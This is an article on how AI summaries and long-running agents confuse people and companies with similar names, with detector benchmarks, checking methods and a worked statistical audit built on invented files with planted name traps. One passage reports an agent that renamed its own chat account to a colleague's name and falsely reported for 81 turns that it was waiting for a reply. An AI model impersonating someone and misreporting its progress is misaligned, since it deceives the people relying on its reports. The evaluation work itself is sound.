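In December 2025 the Sipekne'katik First Nation in Nova Scotia cancelled a concert by the fiddler Ashley MacIsaac because of a false AI Overview, the summary Google shows with search results. It stated that MacIsaac had been convicted of sexual offences and was on the national sex offender registry. According to Global News' *N.S. fiddler Ashley MacIssac says AI content may have defamed him*, MacIsaac later learned that the claims came from articles about a man in Atlantic Canada with the same last name. Boing Boing's *Musician falsely accused of sex crimes by Google AI* also describes the summary as a blend of two men's biographies.

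The First Nation apologised and Google amended the results. A Google spokesperson said when its features misinterpret web content or miss context, the company uses those examples to improve them. MacIsaac sued for $1.5 million in February 2026 and ended the suit with a notice filed on 29 July, as 105.9 The Region (2026) reported. Earlier in the year, Seekyoursounds noted that no court had tested the claims. Google hasn't published a technical account either, so the explanation of how the mix-up happened comes from MacIsaac and the press.

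If that explanation is right, a claim-by-claim check could easily have missed the conflation, since each claim may have been true of someone called MacIsaac. The two men shared only a last name, so requiring a matching first name, occupation or home town before attributing a criminal record to anyone would probably have prevented the mix-up.

### How well detectors find entity errors

Researchers have tested several detectors on wrong entities, but rarely on mix-ups between two entities that both belong in the text. *PLAINQAFACT* (You and Guo, 2025) used 200 plain-language summaries of medical studies and made a false copy of each by replacing diseases, viruses and other terms with related ones from a medical vocabulary. The table gives each detector's AUC, the percentage chance that it scores a random correct summary above a random false one. Guessing would give 50.

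| Detector | Method | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | model as judge | 98.4 |
| PlainQAFact | questions and answers | 90.2 |
| QAFactEval | questions and answers | 89.4 |
| AlignScore | trained to match claims with passages | 75.9 |
| QuestEval | questions and answers | 66.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | model as judge | 65.7 |
| SummaC | entailment | 61.7 |
| DAE | entailment | 56.8 |

This test is easier than detecting the swap of Halden and Brightwater. The replacement terms come from outside the study, so checking whether each term occurs in the source would catch many of them. You and Guo also altered terms throughout each summary and chose replacements that contradicted the original, which gave a detector several chances to find an error. An entailment program that scores 57 or 62 here is unlikely to detect a swap of just one pair of names.

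GPT-4o's lead is also less secure than it looks. On summaries written by language models, its AUC was 75.7 and PlainQAFact's was 66.1, but faulty labels explain some of PlainQAFact's lower score. You and Guo checked 109 of PlainQAFact's apparent errors on those summaries and found that 48 per cent were mistakes in the dataset's labels.

Another approach needs no source: a detector can treat words as suspect if a language model gives them a low probability. Yeh, Kamachee and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Can Your Uncertainty Scores Detect Hallucinated Entity?*, comparing five ways of calculating uncertainty with 17 open models. They used HalluEntity, a set of 157 biographies written by ChatGPT. Its 18,785 labelled "entities" include any meaningful phrase, such as "strategic thinking", not just names. About 15 per cent are false.

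The choice of calculation mattered more than the choice of model. With Llama 3 8B, the plain probability of each word had an AUC of 0.57, close to chance. The best method, Focus, reached 0.78. It scores only keywords, adjusts for how rare each word is, and carries over uncertainty from earlier words. At its best setting, it flagged 66 per cent of the false phrases, and 38 per cent of the phrases it flagged were false. In a biography with 100 phrases, 15 of them false, it would flag 10 of the false phrases and about 16 true ones.

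A model's uncertainty is an especially poor guide to identity errors. A model that has mistaken the auditor for the director may show no uncertainty when it writes the auditor's name, while an unusual name can get a high uncertainty score even when it is correct. HalluEntity also takes its labels from FActScore's results on single facts, and it isn't designed to test for two people blended under one name.

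*LongNovel* comes closest to the documents that agents handle. Its test set has 600 summaries of Chinese and English fiction, half of them faulty, with source texts of 16,000 to 100,000 tokens. One of its eight error types, "entity hallucination", covers wrong pronouns and reversed roles as well as wrongly described people, organisations and places, so swapping Halden and Brightwater would count. Each score below is the average of the percentage of faulty summaries that the model caught and the percentage of correct ones that it accepted.

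| Model as judge | 16,000 tokens | 32,000 | 64,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v4-flash | 78.5 | 81.0 | 83.0 | 83.0 |
| GPT-5.2-chat | 78.5 | 77.0 | 81.0 | 74.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.5 | 66.5 | 68.0 | 67.0 |
| Qwen3 8B, trained on the task | 77.3 | 77.0 | 80.0 | 76.0 |
| Qwen3 8B | 56.8 | 60.8 | 53.3 | 48.0 |
| MiniCheck 7B | 50.0 | 39.2 | 42.0 | 31.0 |

After training, a small open model matched GPT-5.2-chat. The two longest lengths have only 100 summaries each, so differences of a few points there mean little. MiniCheck caught no more than 2 per cent of the faulty summaries at any length, and at 100,000 tokens it accepted only 62 per cent of the correct ones. The table doesn't include the strongest general-purpose models of late 2026, which may well do better.

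These scores cover all eight error types together. A judge gets full credit for rejecting a summary that has a wrong number and a wrong name, even if it detected only the wrong number. None of the eight types covers replacing a name with a vague description such as "a supplier", so these instructions give a judge no reason to reject one.

False alarms are a bigger problem in an office, where fewer summaries are faulty, than in a benchmark where half are. At 32,000 tokens, DeepSeek-v4-flash caught 87 per cent of the faulty summaries but also rejected 25 per cent of the correct ones. At those rates, if 50 of 1,000 summaries were faulty, it would raise about 44 true alarms and 238 false ones.

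The order of the prompt matters too, and changing it adds no overhead. At 16,000 tokens, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 75.5 when the summary came after the source and 59.0 when it came before. GPT-5.2-chat scored the same either way at that length.

### Questions about each entity

A better check starts from the registry and prepares questions about each entity that matters. One reader answers them from the source, another answers them from the summary alone, and a program compares the answers. For the Halden file, the results might look like this:

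| Question | From the contracts | From the summary | Likely error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which company pays the late penalty? | C2 | C1 | substitution or conflation |
| How many companies have contracts with the buyer? | 2 | 1 | conflation |
| How many agreements does C1 have? | 2 | 1 | split, or an omission |
| Which company must give 90 days' notice? | C2 | can't tell | genericization |

PlainQAFact and QAFactEval work similarly but write their own questions. They pick a phrase from the summary, have a model write a question with that phrase as the answer, and look for the answer in the source. The choice of phrase affects which errors they catch. "Who owes the penalty?" exposes the swap of Halden and Brightwater, but "What does Brightwater owe?" may not, because a program can find "a penalty of 2 per cent" in the source without checking who owes it.

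PlainQAFact compares answers by similarity of meaning, and would probably rate "Halden Metals AS" and "Halden Metals Trading Ltd" as very similar. For an identity check, the answers should be identifiers, which either match or don't. The reader of the summary must also be allowed to answer "can't tell", or it will guess and hide a genericization.

Checking a summary with twenty questions takes 40 short answers the first time, 20 from the source and 20 from the summary. Each later summary takes only 20, because the source answers change only if the file does. The evidence is encouraging but indirect. Two of the question-based programs had an AUC of about 90 on replaced medical terms, while the third had 66, so the results depend heavily on the quality of the questions. A fixed list avoids unanswerable questions, which caused 15 of the 109 errors that You and Guo examined.

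The check misses mistakes in facts that no question covers. It can also fail if the same model answers from both texts and makes the same mistake twice, so a person should confirm the answers against the source.

### Tracing claims to passages and identifiers

Chiang and Lee's method suggests a stricter rule for documents that somebody will act on. Each claim must come with the passage it is based on, the identifier of the entity in the claim, and the identifier of the entity in the passage. Ordinary code then compares the two identifiers:

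| Claim in the summary | Entity in the claim | Passage | Entity in the passage | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightwater owes a 2 per cent penalty | Brightwater | penalty clause | Halden | reject |
| Anna Berg, the director, checked the invoices | P1 | audit report | P2 | reject |
| A supplier must give 90 days' notice | none | notice clause | C2 | reject |

The last row shows an advantage over entailment. A vague claim fails because it has no identifier, even though it is true.

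The program that extracts the claims has to replace pronouns and short descriptions with names before it separates the sentences. Xie and Ni's program has no separate step for this. They found that asking for names in the prompt made most claims in short news summaries clear enough. But a contract summary is more likely to contain a sentence like "The company then objected", which doesn't identify the company on its own. Xie and Ni check claims against Wikipedia and the open web as well as the source document. The extra sources can hide identity errors, because a wider search is more likely to find a namesake for whom the claim is true.

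Checking takes far fewer tokens if the agent records the source passage for each claim as it writes. *LongNovel* tested a method that has to find the passages afterwards. It splits the summary into pieces, keeping any sentence that starts with a pronoun with the one before, and checks each piece against the matching part of the novel. Each call needed about 37,000 tokens for a 64,000-token text, so 30 claims would need about 1.1 million. If the agent has saved a 500-token passage for each claim, the same 30 checks need 15,000.

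Checking in pieces has mixed results. At 64,000 tokens, it raised GPT-5.2-chat's score from 81 to 83 but lowered DeepSeek-v3's from 68 to 51. A summary fails if any piece fails, so if a judge wrongly rejects 1 per cent of correct pieces, a correct summary with 40 pieces has a one-in-three chance of failing. The tracing rule avoids this only if people look at the rejected claim instead of throwing out the whole summary.

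Tracing can't find an agreement that was left out because of a split, since there is no claim to trace. It also relies on the person or program that assigns the identifiers to get them right. If the agent has wrongly marked the audit report as the director's work, the claim, the passage and the identifier will all match, and tracing will miss the error.

### Renaming entities

A renaming test checks whether an agent's answers change correctly when names in the source change. The evaluator runs the agent on the original file, then on a copy with two names swapped throughout. An agent that has read the file properly should give the same answers with the names swapped.

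Suppose Halden Metals Trading Ltd owes the penalty in the original file, so that Halden Metals AS owes it in the copy. Three agents might answer as follows:

| Agent | Answer for the original | Answer for the copy | Do the answers follow the names? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Trading Ltd | AS | yes, and both are right |
| B | AS | AS | no |
| C | AS | Trading Ltd | yes, but both are wrong |

Agent B prefers one name whatever the file says, perhaps because that name is more familiar or appears more often elsewhere. The test is good at finding this preference. Agent C passes although it is always wrong. It might pick the first company mentioned, and exchanging the names doesn't change the order in which the companies appear. The test measures how much an agent depends on particular names, so the evaluator still needs the right answers to find agents like C.

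The name-swap test takes two full runs, plus a third on the unchanged original to see how often the answers vary by chance. The swap has to include abbreviations, email addresses, file names and signature blocks. Even then, the swapped copy will describe a firm with the Norwegian label "AS" as a British company, which could confuse a careful model. Replacing both names with new ones that give no clue to nationality avoids this problem.

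When two people share a name, the evaluator can make a copy of the text with one of them renamed, as in the earlier test that changed Halden Metals Trading Ltd to Brightwater Shipping Ltd, and see whether the mistakes disappear. Search-and-replace can't make this copy because someone has to decide which woman each "Anna Berg" refers to, and those decisions are most of the work of building an answer key.

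There is little evidence on how many errors renaming exposes. Drożdż and Heilbron used invented words for objects, which made little difference to accuracy. But every object in their short stories had a different name, so a model was unlikely to confuse them.

### Counting names and descriptions

The cheapest identity check only counts. A program searches the source and the summary for every name in the registry, and for descriptions such as "a supplier" or "the company" that no name in the same text explains. For the twice-compacted Halden notes in the previous section, the counts would be:

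| | Before compaction | Second summary |
|---|---|---|
| Companies with a name | 2 | 0 |
| Descriptions of a company with no name to explain them | 0 | 1 |
| People's names that fit one registry entry | 0 | 0 |
| People's names that fit two entries | 2 | 1 |

The genericization is obvious in the first two rows. In the last row, "Anna Berg" doesn't identify which person is meant, because more than one person in this file has that name. A checking program should accept a shared name only when a role or an identifier appears beside it. Otherwise, it would miss the loss of "director" and "auditor".

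This takes a fraction of a second and needs no language model, except in harder cases where a program has to decide whether the text names the company that "the company" refers to. Counting can find a real loss of information, as it did when Miao and colleagues counted generic words for relatives in their models' notes.

A low count isn't always a fault, since a good summary may leave out a firm that no longer matters. The evaluator should list the required entities in advance. Counting also doesn't catch the swap of Halden and Brightwater, because both versions of that summary use each name twice.

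## Auditing an agent across sessions: a worked example

Before letting an agent send letters on its own, a buyer needs to know how often the agent will name the wrong company or person after six sessions of work. The audit below follows the Halden review from the contracts to the final letter. Its files, counts and limits are invented, but the arithmetic would be the same with real ones.

### Files with planted confusions

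The evaluator writes a program that turns the Halden file into 300 versions, each with its own names, amounts and document order. Every version contains the same traps, shown here with the Halden names.

| Planted in every file | Error it may provoke |
|---|---|
| "Halden" is short for both C1 and C2 | conflation |
| "The Supplier" means C1 in one contract and C2 in another | conflation, substitution |
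| The director and the auditor are both Anna Berg | conflation, substitution |
| C1 changes its name in the fourth session | split |
| A guarantor appears once, in a signature block | genericization |
| A letter mentions Halden Logistics, which has no contract with the buyer | conflation |

The registry serves as the answer key. The agent sees it only if the buyer will also supply one in real use.

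*DISCERN* (Ahuja, Tanov and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar test for sales agents, with invented firms such as Zephyron Cloud Solutions and Zephyron Cloud Systems in the same memory. The better systems recalled more than 90 per cent of stable facts. But when a name was ambiguous and the agent should have asked which firm the user meant, only the researchers' own system did so more than 40 per cent of the time. A single average would have hidden this weakness. The test also includes questions about firms that nobody had discussed but whose names resembled real entries. Halden Logistics serves the same purpose here.

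### Questions and saved states

The evaluator fixes the questions before the first run, so that nobody can adjust them to suit the agent's answers.

| Session | New material | Question or task | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C1's contract | Who signed for the company? | P1 |
| 2 | C2's contract | How many companies have contracts with the buyer? | two |
| 3 | C2's late delivery and penalty clause | Which company owes a penalty? | C2 |
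| 4 | C1's new name and second agreement | How many agreements does the Norwegian company have? | two |
| 5 | Amendment to C1's contract | Who has to sign it? | P1 |
| 6 | Reminder about the penalty | Write the claim letter | addressed to C2 |
| 6 | None | What notice must Halden Logistics give? | the file has no such contract |

Each session also repeats the earlier questions, because asking only at the end would show that the agent had lost a fact but not when it lost it. *MemTrace* (Long, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested memory systems this way, asking about the same fact at up to eight points in a user's history. One model's accuracy on current facts fell from 69 per cent at the early checkpoints to 33 per cent at the late ones.

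Asking a question can change the result, because the agent may write its answer into its notes. The evaluator therefore asks each question in a copy of the session and deletes it afterwards. The questions also avoid full names, which could remind the agent of something it had lost.

At each of the five transfers between sessions, the program saves the memory store, the summary before and after compaction, the handoff note, and the text the next session starts with. It also logs which documents the agent opened.

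### The control run

Every file goes through a second run with distinctive names, as in the earlier renaming tests. C2 becomes Brightwater Shipping Ltd, the auditor has a name of her own, and everything else stays the same. For each kind of error, the table shows how many files contain at least one.

| Error | Similar names | Distinctive names |
|---|---|---|
| Conflation | 8 | 0 |
| Split | 3 | 2 |
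| Substitution | 0 | 0 |
| Genericization | 9 | 8 |
| Any identity error | 18 | 10 |
| Right entity, but a missing or outdated fact | 24 | 23 |

Two of the files with similar names had both a genericization and a conflation, so 20 errors occurred in 18 files. The similar names seem to have caused the conflations, but they had little effect on vague descriptions or ordinary forgetting. Clearer names would therefore help with the conflations, but most of the other errors would remain.

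An experiment in *MemDoctor* (Jiang, Liao and colleagues, 2026) shows how a result can mislead without a control. They gave a model the correct record and two others that closely resembled the question, and 8 per cent of the answers went wrong. When they instead added two of the least similar records, 8 per cent also went wrong. Without this comparison, the errors in the first test could have been blamed on the added records' similarity to the question.

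### Finding the first wrong stage

The audit divides the work into four stages. The agent *reads* a document and works out whom it concerns, *stores* the fact, *hands it over* to later sessions, and *writes* the answer or letter. For each error, the evaluator goes through the saved states in order and stops at the first one where the identity is wrong or lost. In one of the 18 files, the penalty went through these states:

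| Saved state | What it contains | Company |
|---|---|---|
| Contract, session 3 | Halden Metals Trading Ltd pays 2 per cent | C2 |
| Memory store, session 3 | Halden Trading: owes 2 per cent penalty | C2 |
| Handoff note, session 3 to 4 | The supplier owes a 2 per cent penalty | lost |
| Memory store, session 5 | Halden Metals AS: owes 2 per cent penalty | C1 |
| Letter, session 6 | Claim addressed to Halden Metals AS | C1 |

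Only the letter would cost the buyer money, but the error began earlier, when the agent failed to preserve the company's identity in the handoff note. To check that the note was the cause, the evaluator corrects it and reruns the later sessions. If the letter then goes to C2, the handoff step needs repair rather than the letter-writing step.

A different paper also titled *MemTrace* (Deng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) defines the origin of a failure in much the same way, as the earliest faulty operation whose correction would have made the answer correct. Jiang and colleagues applied such corrections to 467 failures and traced 394 of them to a stage. Finding the origin automatically is harder. With GPT-5.4, the better of Deng and colleagues' two methods identified the faulty operation in only 46 per cent of 160 cases. A person should therefore read the saved states, which is manageable for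 18 files.

A failure can originate long before it becomes visible. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) analysed 95 failed runs and placed the typical origin less than a fifth of the way through. They describe an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some code was. The agent renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and reported for the next 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. The substitution is clear in the run, but the final result shows only an unfinished task. Claude annotated the runs, so the timings are a model's judgement.

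Attributing a failure to a single origin can also hide other faults. *EvalMem* (2026) instead lists every stage that failed. This helps with repairs, because if the store would have misfiled the penalty even with a correct note, fixing the note won't be enough. The audit counts each failure under its first faulty stage and lists the others.

Published studies disagree about where most failures start, so the buyer can't rely on their proportions. Of the failures that Jiang and colleagues traced, 62 per cent began before the answer stage. In *MemSyco-Bench* (2026), which tested three memory systems, 61 to 62 per cent of errors occurred after the system had retrieved the right memory. Long and colleagues report that, in a sample of 300 questions, a search could find the relevant session in 220 failed cases and missed it in 21. But they used the same separate search program to judge all 13 systems,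 so a system whose own store had lost the fact could still count as having failed to use it.

### Multiplying the stage rates

The evaluator also tests each stage alone on the 300 files with similar names, giving it correct input every time. Reading succeeds in 0.98 of the files, storing in 0.96, handing over in 0.95 and writing in 0.97. If the stages are independent, the proportion of files without an identity error should be

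0.98 × 0.96 × 0.95 × 0.97 = 0.87

Small losses add up over repeated handoffs too. A success rate of 0.98 per handoff gives 0.98¹⁰ = 0.82 after ten.

Independence means that a file that gets through one stage is no more likely than any other to get through the next. This is often false, because a file with especially confusing names may cause trouble at every stage. Without independence, the overall success rate can be anywhere from 86 to 95 per cent. It is at least 86 per cent because the four failure rates add up to 14 per cent, and at most 95 per cent because handing over alone fails in 5 per cent of files. For the ten handoffs, the range is 80 to 98 per cent, with 98 per cent reached if the same 2 per cent of files fail every time. These limits assume that the stages perform as well in a full run as they do alone, and that no later stage repairs an earlier mistake.

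In the full runs, 282 of the 300 files had no identity error, a rate of 0.94 compared with the predicted 0.87. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.91 to 0.96. The table shows why the prediction was too low.

| Stage | Failed when tested alone | Already wrong in the full run | First errors in the full run | Success among files still right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read | 6 | 0 | 6 | 294/300 = 0.980 |
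| Store | 12 | 5 | 7 | 287/294 = 0.976 |
| Hand over | 15 | 12 | 3 | 284/287 = 0.990 |
| Write | 9 | 7 | 2 | 282/284 = 0.993 |

Most of the files that failed at handing over had already gone wrong at reading or storing. Multiplying the rates in the last column gives exactly 0.94, because each rate is calculated only from the files that were still right when they reached that stage. But the evaluator can't know those rates without doing the full runs, so the rates can't replace the direct measurement.

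*APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) made the same comparison with 19 models on chains of up to 20 software tasks. For the longest chains, multiplying the individual success rates gave a predicted success rate of 41 per cent, but the actual rate was 74 per cent. Part of the gap comes from the grading, which didn't recheck every intermediate task. Wan and colleagues think the rest arises because a model that completes the early tasks in a setting tends to complete the later ones.

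By contrast, Mittal (2026) found in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* that a curve with a constant success rate per step fitted better than two alternatives in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. The models were older ones, such as GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku. Even in this study, a constant rate is only an approximation, because single-step accuracy fell from 0.58 in the first third of long runs to 0.44 in the last third.

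Errors can also cause more errors. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, had models keep a running total and planted wrong totals earlier in the conversation. The more mistakes the history contained, the less accurate the later steps were, although models that reasoned before answering were largely unaffected. For an audit, this means that the average accuracy over all steps includes steps that earlier mistakes made less accurate. Raising that average to the power of the number of steps can therefore understate the chance of a run with no mistakes.

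Testing only a few sessions can instead make an agent look too good. In four experiments, *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) gave two open models the same task at two lengths. Both models were less accurate on the shared first steps when the task was twice as long, largely because the longer task also came with longer lists of data. A three-session test is therefore a poor substitute for the first three sessions of a six-session test.

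*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) popularized the idea of a constant failure rate, offering it as a baseline for comparison. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey, likewise treats independent compounding as a useful starting assumption that nobody has confirmed as a law. The buyer can use the assumption the same way in the audit, relying on the stage tests to help decide what to repair and on the full runs to decide whether the agent passes.

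### How much testing a claim needs

Suppose an agent makes no errors of some kind in n independent files. If its true error rate were p, the chance of this would be (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5 per cent gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result. For 300 files,

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 0.0099

The upper bound is therefore about 1 per cent. With no errors in n files, the bound is roughly 3/n, so ruling out a rate above 0.1 per cent takes about 3,000 files. With one error, the bound for 300 files is 1.6 per cent, and getting it down to 1 per cent takes about 470 files.

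This audit calculates its bounds from the exact binomial distribution because the usual formula for a margin of error would wrongly give a margin of zero. That formula estimates the margin from the variation in the results, and a test with no errors has no variation. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against the formula for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions.

Counting mentions instead of files can make a small test look large. Suppose an evaluator checks 1,000 mentions, 20 for each of 50 entities. If the agent has mistaken C2 for C1 once, it will probably get many of C2's other mentions wrong as well. *GYROval* (2026) gives the standard correction, called the design effect, for groups of m measurements with a correlation of ρ:

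design effect = 1 + ρ × (m − 1)

With ρ = 0.3, this is 1 + 0.3 × 19 = 6.7, so the 1,000 mentions are worth about 1,000/6.7 = 149 independent ones. If none of them were wrong, the upper bound on the error rate would be 2 per cent, compared with 0.3 per cent for 1,000 independent mentions. The correlation has to be estimated from an earlier test that produced some errors, because a test without errors gives no way to estimate it.

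When there are errors, the evaluator can calculate the margin directly from the groups. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) does this by adding a term for every pair of results in the same group. The term is positive when both results are above the average or both are below it, so groups that succeed or fail together widen the margin. According to *GYROval*, such methods become unreliable with fewer than about 50 groups.

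Entities in the same file aren't independent either, since one confusion can affect both Haldens. The audit therefore counts each file once for each type of error, however many mentions are wrong. Running the same file several times adds less information than running new files. Zhao cites an analysis of tests by the evaluation group METR, in which the runs all succeeded or all failed in 83 per cent of sets of repeated runs, compared with about 60 per cent expected if the runs were independent.

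Small tests can also exaggerate the difference between systems. Ahuja and colleagues had only 15 questions of the type with ambiguous names. Their system scored 0.80, equivalent to 12 correct answers, with a 95 per cent interval of roughly 52 to 96 per cent. The best competing system scored 0.40, equivalent to six correct answers, with an interval of roughly 16 to 68 per cent. The lead is encouraging, but its size is very uncertain.

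### Limits and a verdict

The buyer weights each error by the harm it is likely to cause. A conflation or substitution could send a claim or confidential terms to the wrong party, so each counts 20. A split or a vague reference usually leads only to some extra checking, so each counts 1. The weighted total for the 20 errors is 8 × 20 + 3 + 9 = 172, and conflations account for 93 per cent of it.

Ahuja and colleagues also treat a wrong merge as worse than an unnecessary extra entry, because the merge is harder to undo. Keeping entries separate doesn't fully prevent mix-ups, though. Their own store never merges firms, yet it scored 82 per cent on questions that tested for mixed-up facts, compared with 90 per cent for an agent that searched the original conversations.

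The buyer can use the weighted total to set priorities, but shouldn't use it to decide whether the agent passes. An agent that wrote "a supplier" in 172 files and made no other errors would have the same total but need a very different repair. The buyer therefore sets a separate limit for each type of error before the test. Long and colleagues similarly set separate limits when they checked their benchmark for faulty questions, allowing under 5 per cent for one defect and under 10 per cent for another.

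An agent meets a limit if the upper 95 per cent bound is below it and fails if the lower bound is above it. Otherwise the test is inconclusive.

| Error | Files out of 300 | Lower and upper bounds | Limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conflation | 8 | 1.3–4.8% | 1% | fails |
| Substitution | 0 | 0–0.99% | 1% | passes |
| Split | 3 | 0.3–2.6% | 3% | passes |
| Genericization | 9 | 1.6–5.2% | 5% | undecided |

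Each upper bound has up to a 5 per cent chance of being too low, so the chance that at least one of the four is too low could be up to 20 per cent. A buyer who wants 95 per cent confidence in all four together would need about 440 files without a substitution to meet that limit.

These rates apply to files with planted confusions. If only one in ten of the buyer's real files contained confusing names, and the others caused no conflations, the rate over all files would be about 0.3 per cent instead of 2.7. The buyer may still prefer to apply the limit to the confusing files, since those are where a claim is likely to go to the wrong company. The 300 files also share one template, so the results are weak evidence about other kinds of files, such as medical records.

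The buyer's verdict might read:

> This agent conflated two entities in 8 of 300 test files with confusable names, which is above our limit. It may draft claim letters, but a person must check the company named in each letter against the contract before sending it. Substitutions and splits were within their limits. We don't yet know whether vague references are within theirs.

Another 100 files could settle the last point. If there were three more genericizations among them, the total would be 12 in 400 and the upper bound would fall to 4.8 per cent. The buyer has to fix the number of extra files in advance, because adding files until the agent passes would make a lucky pass more likely. If the developer changes how the agent stores and hands over names, the conflation test has to start again, with at least 300 new files and no conflations.
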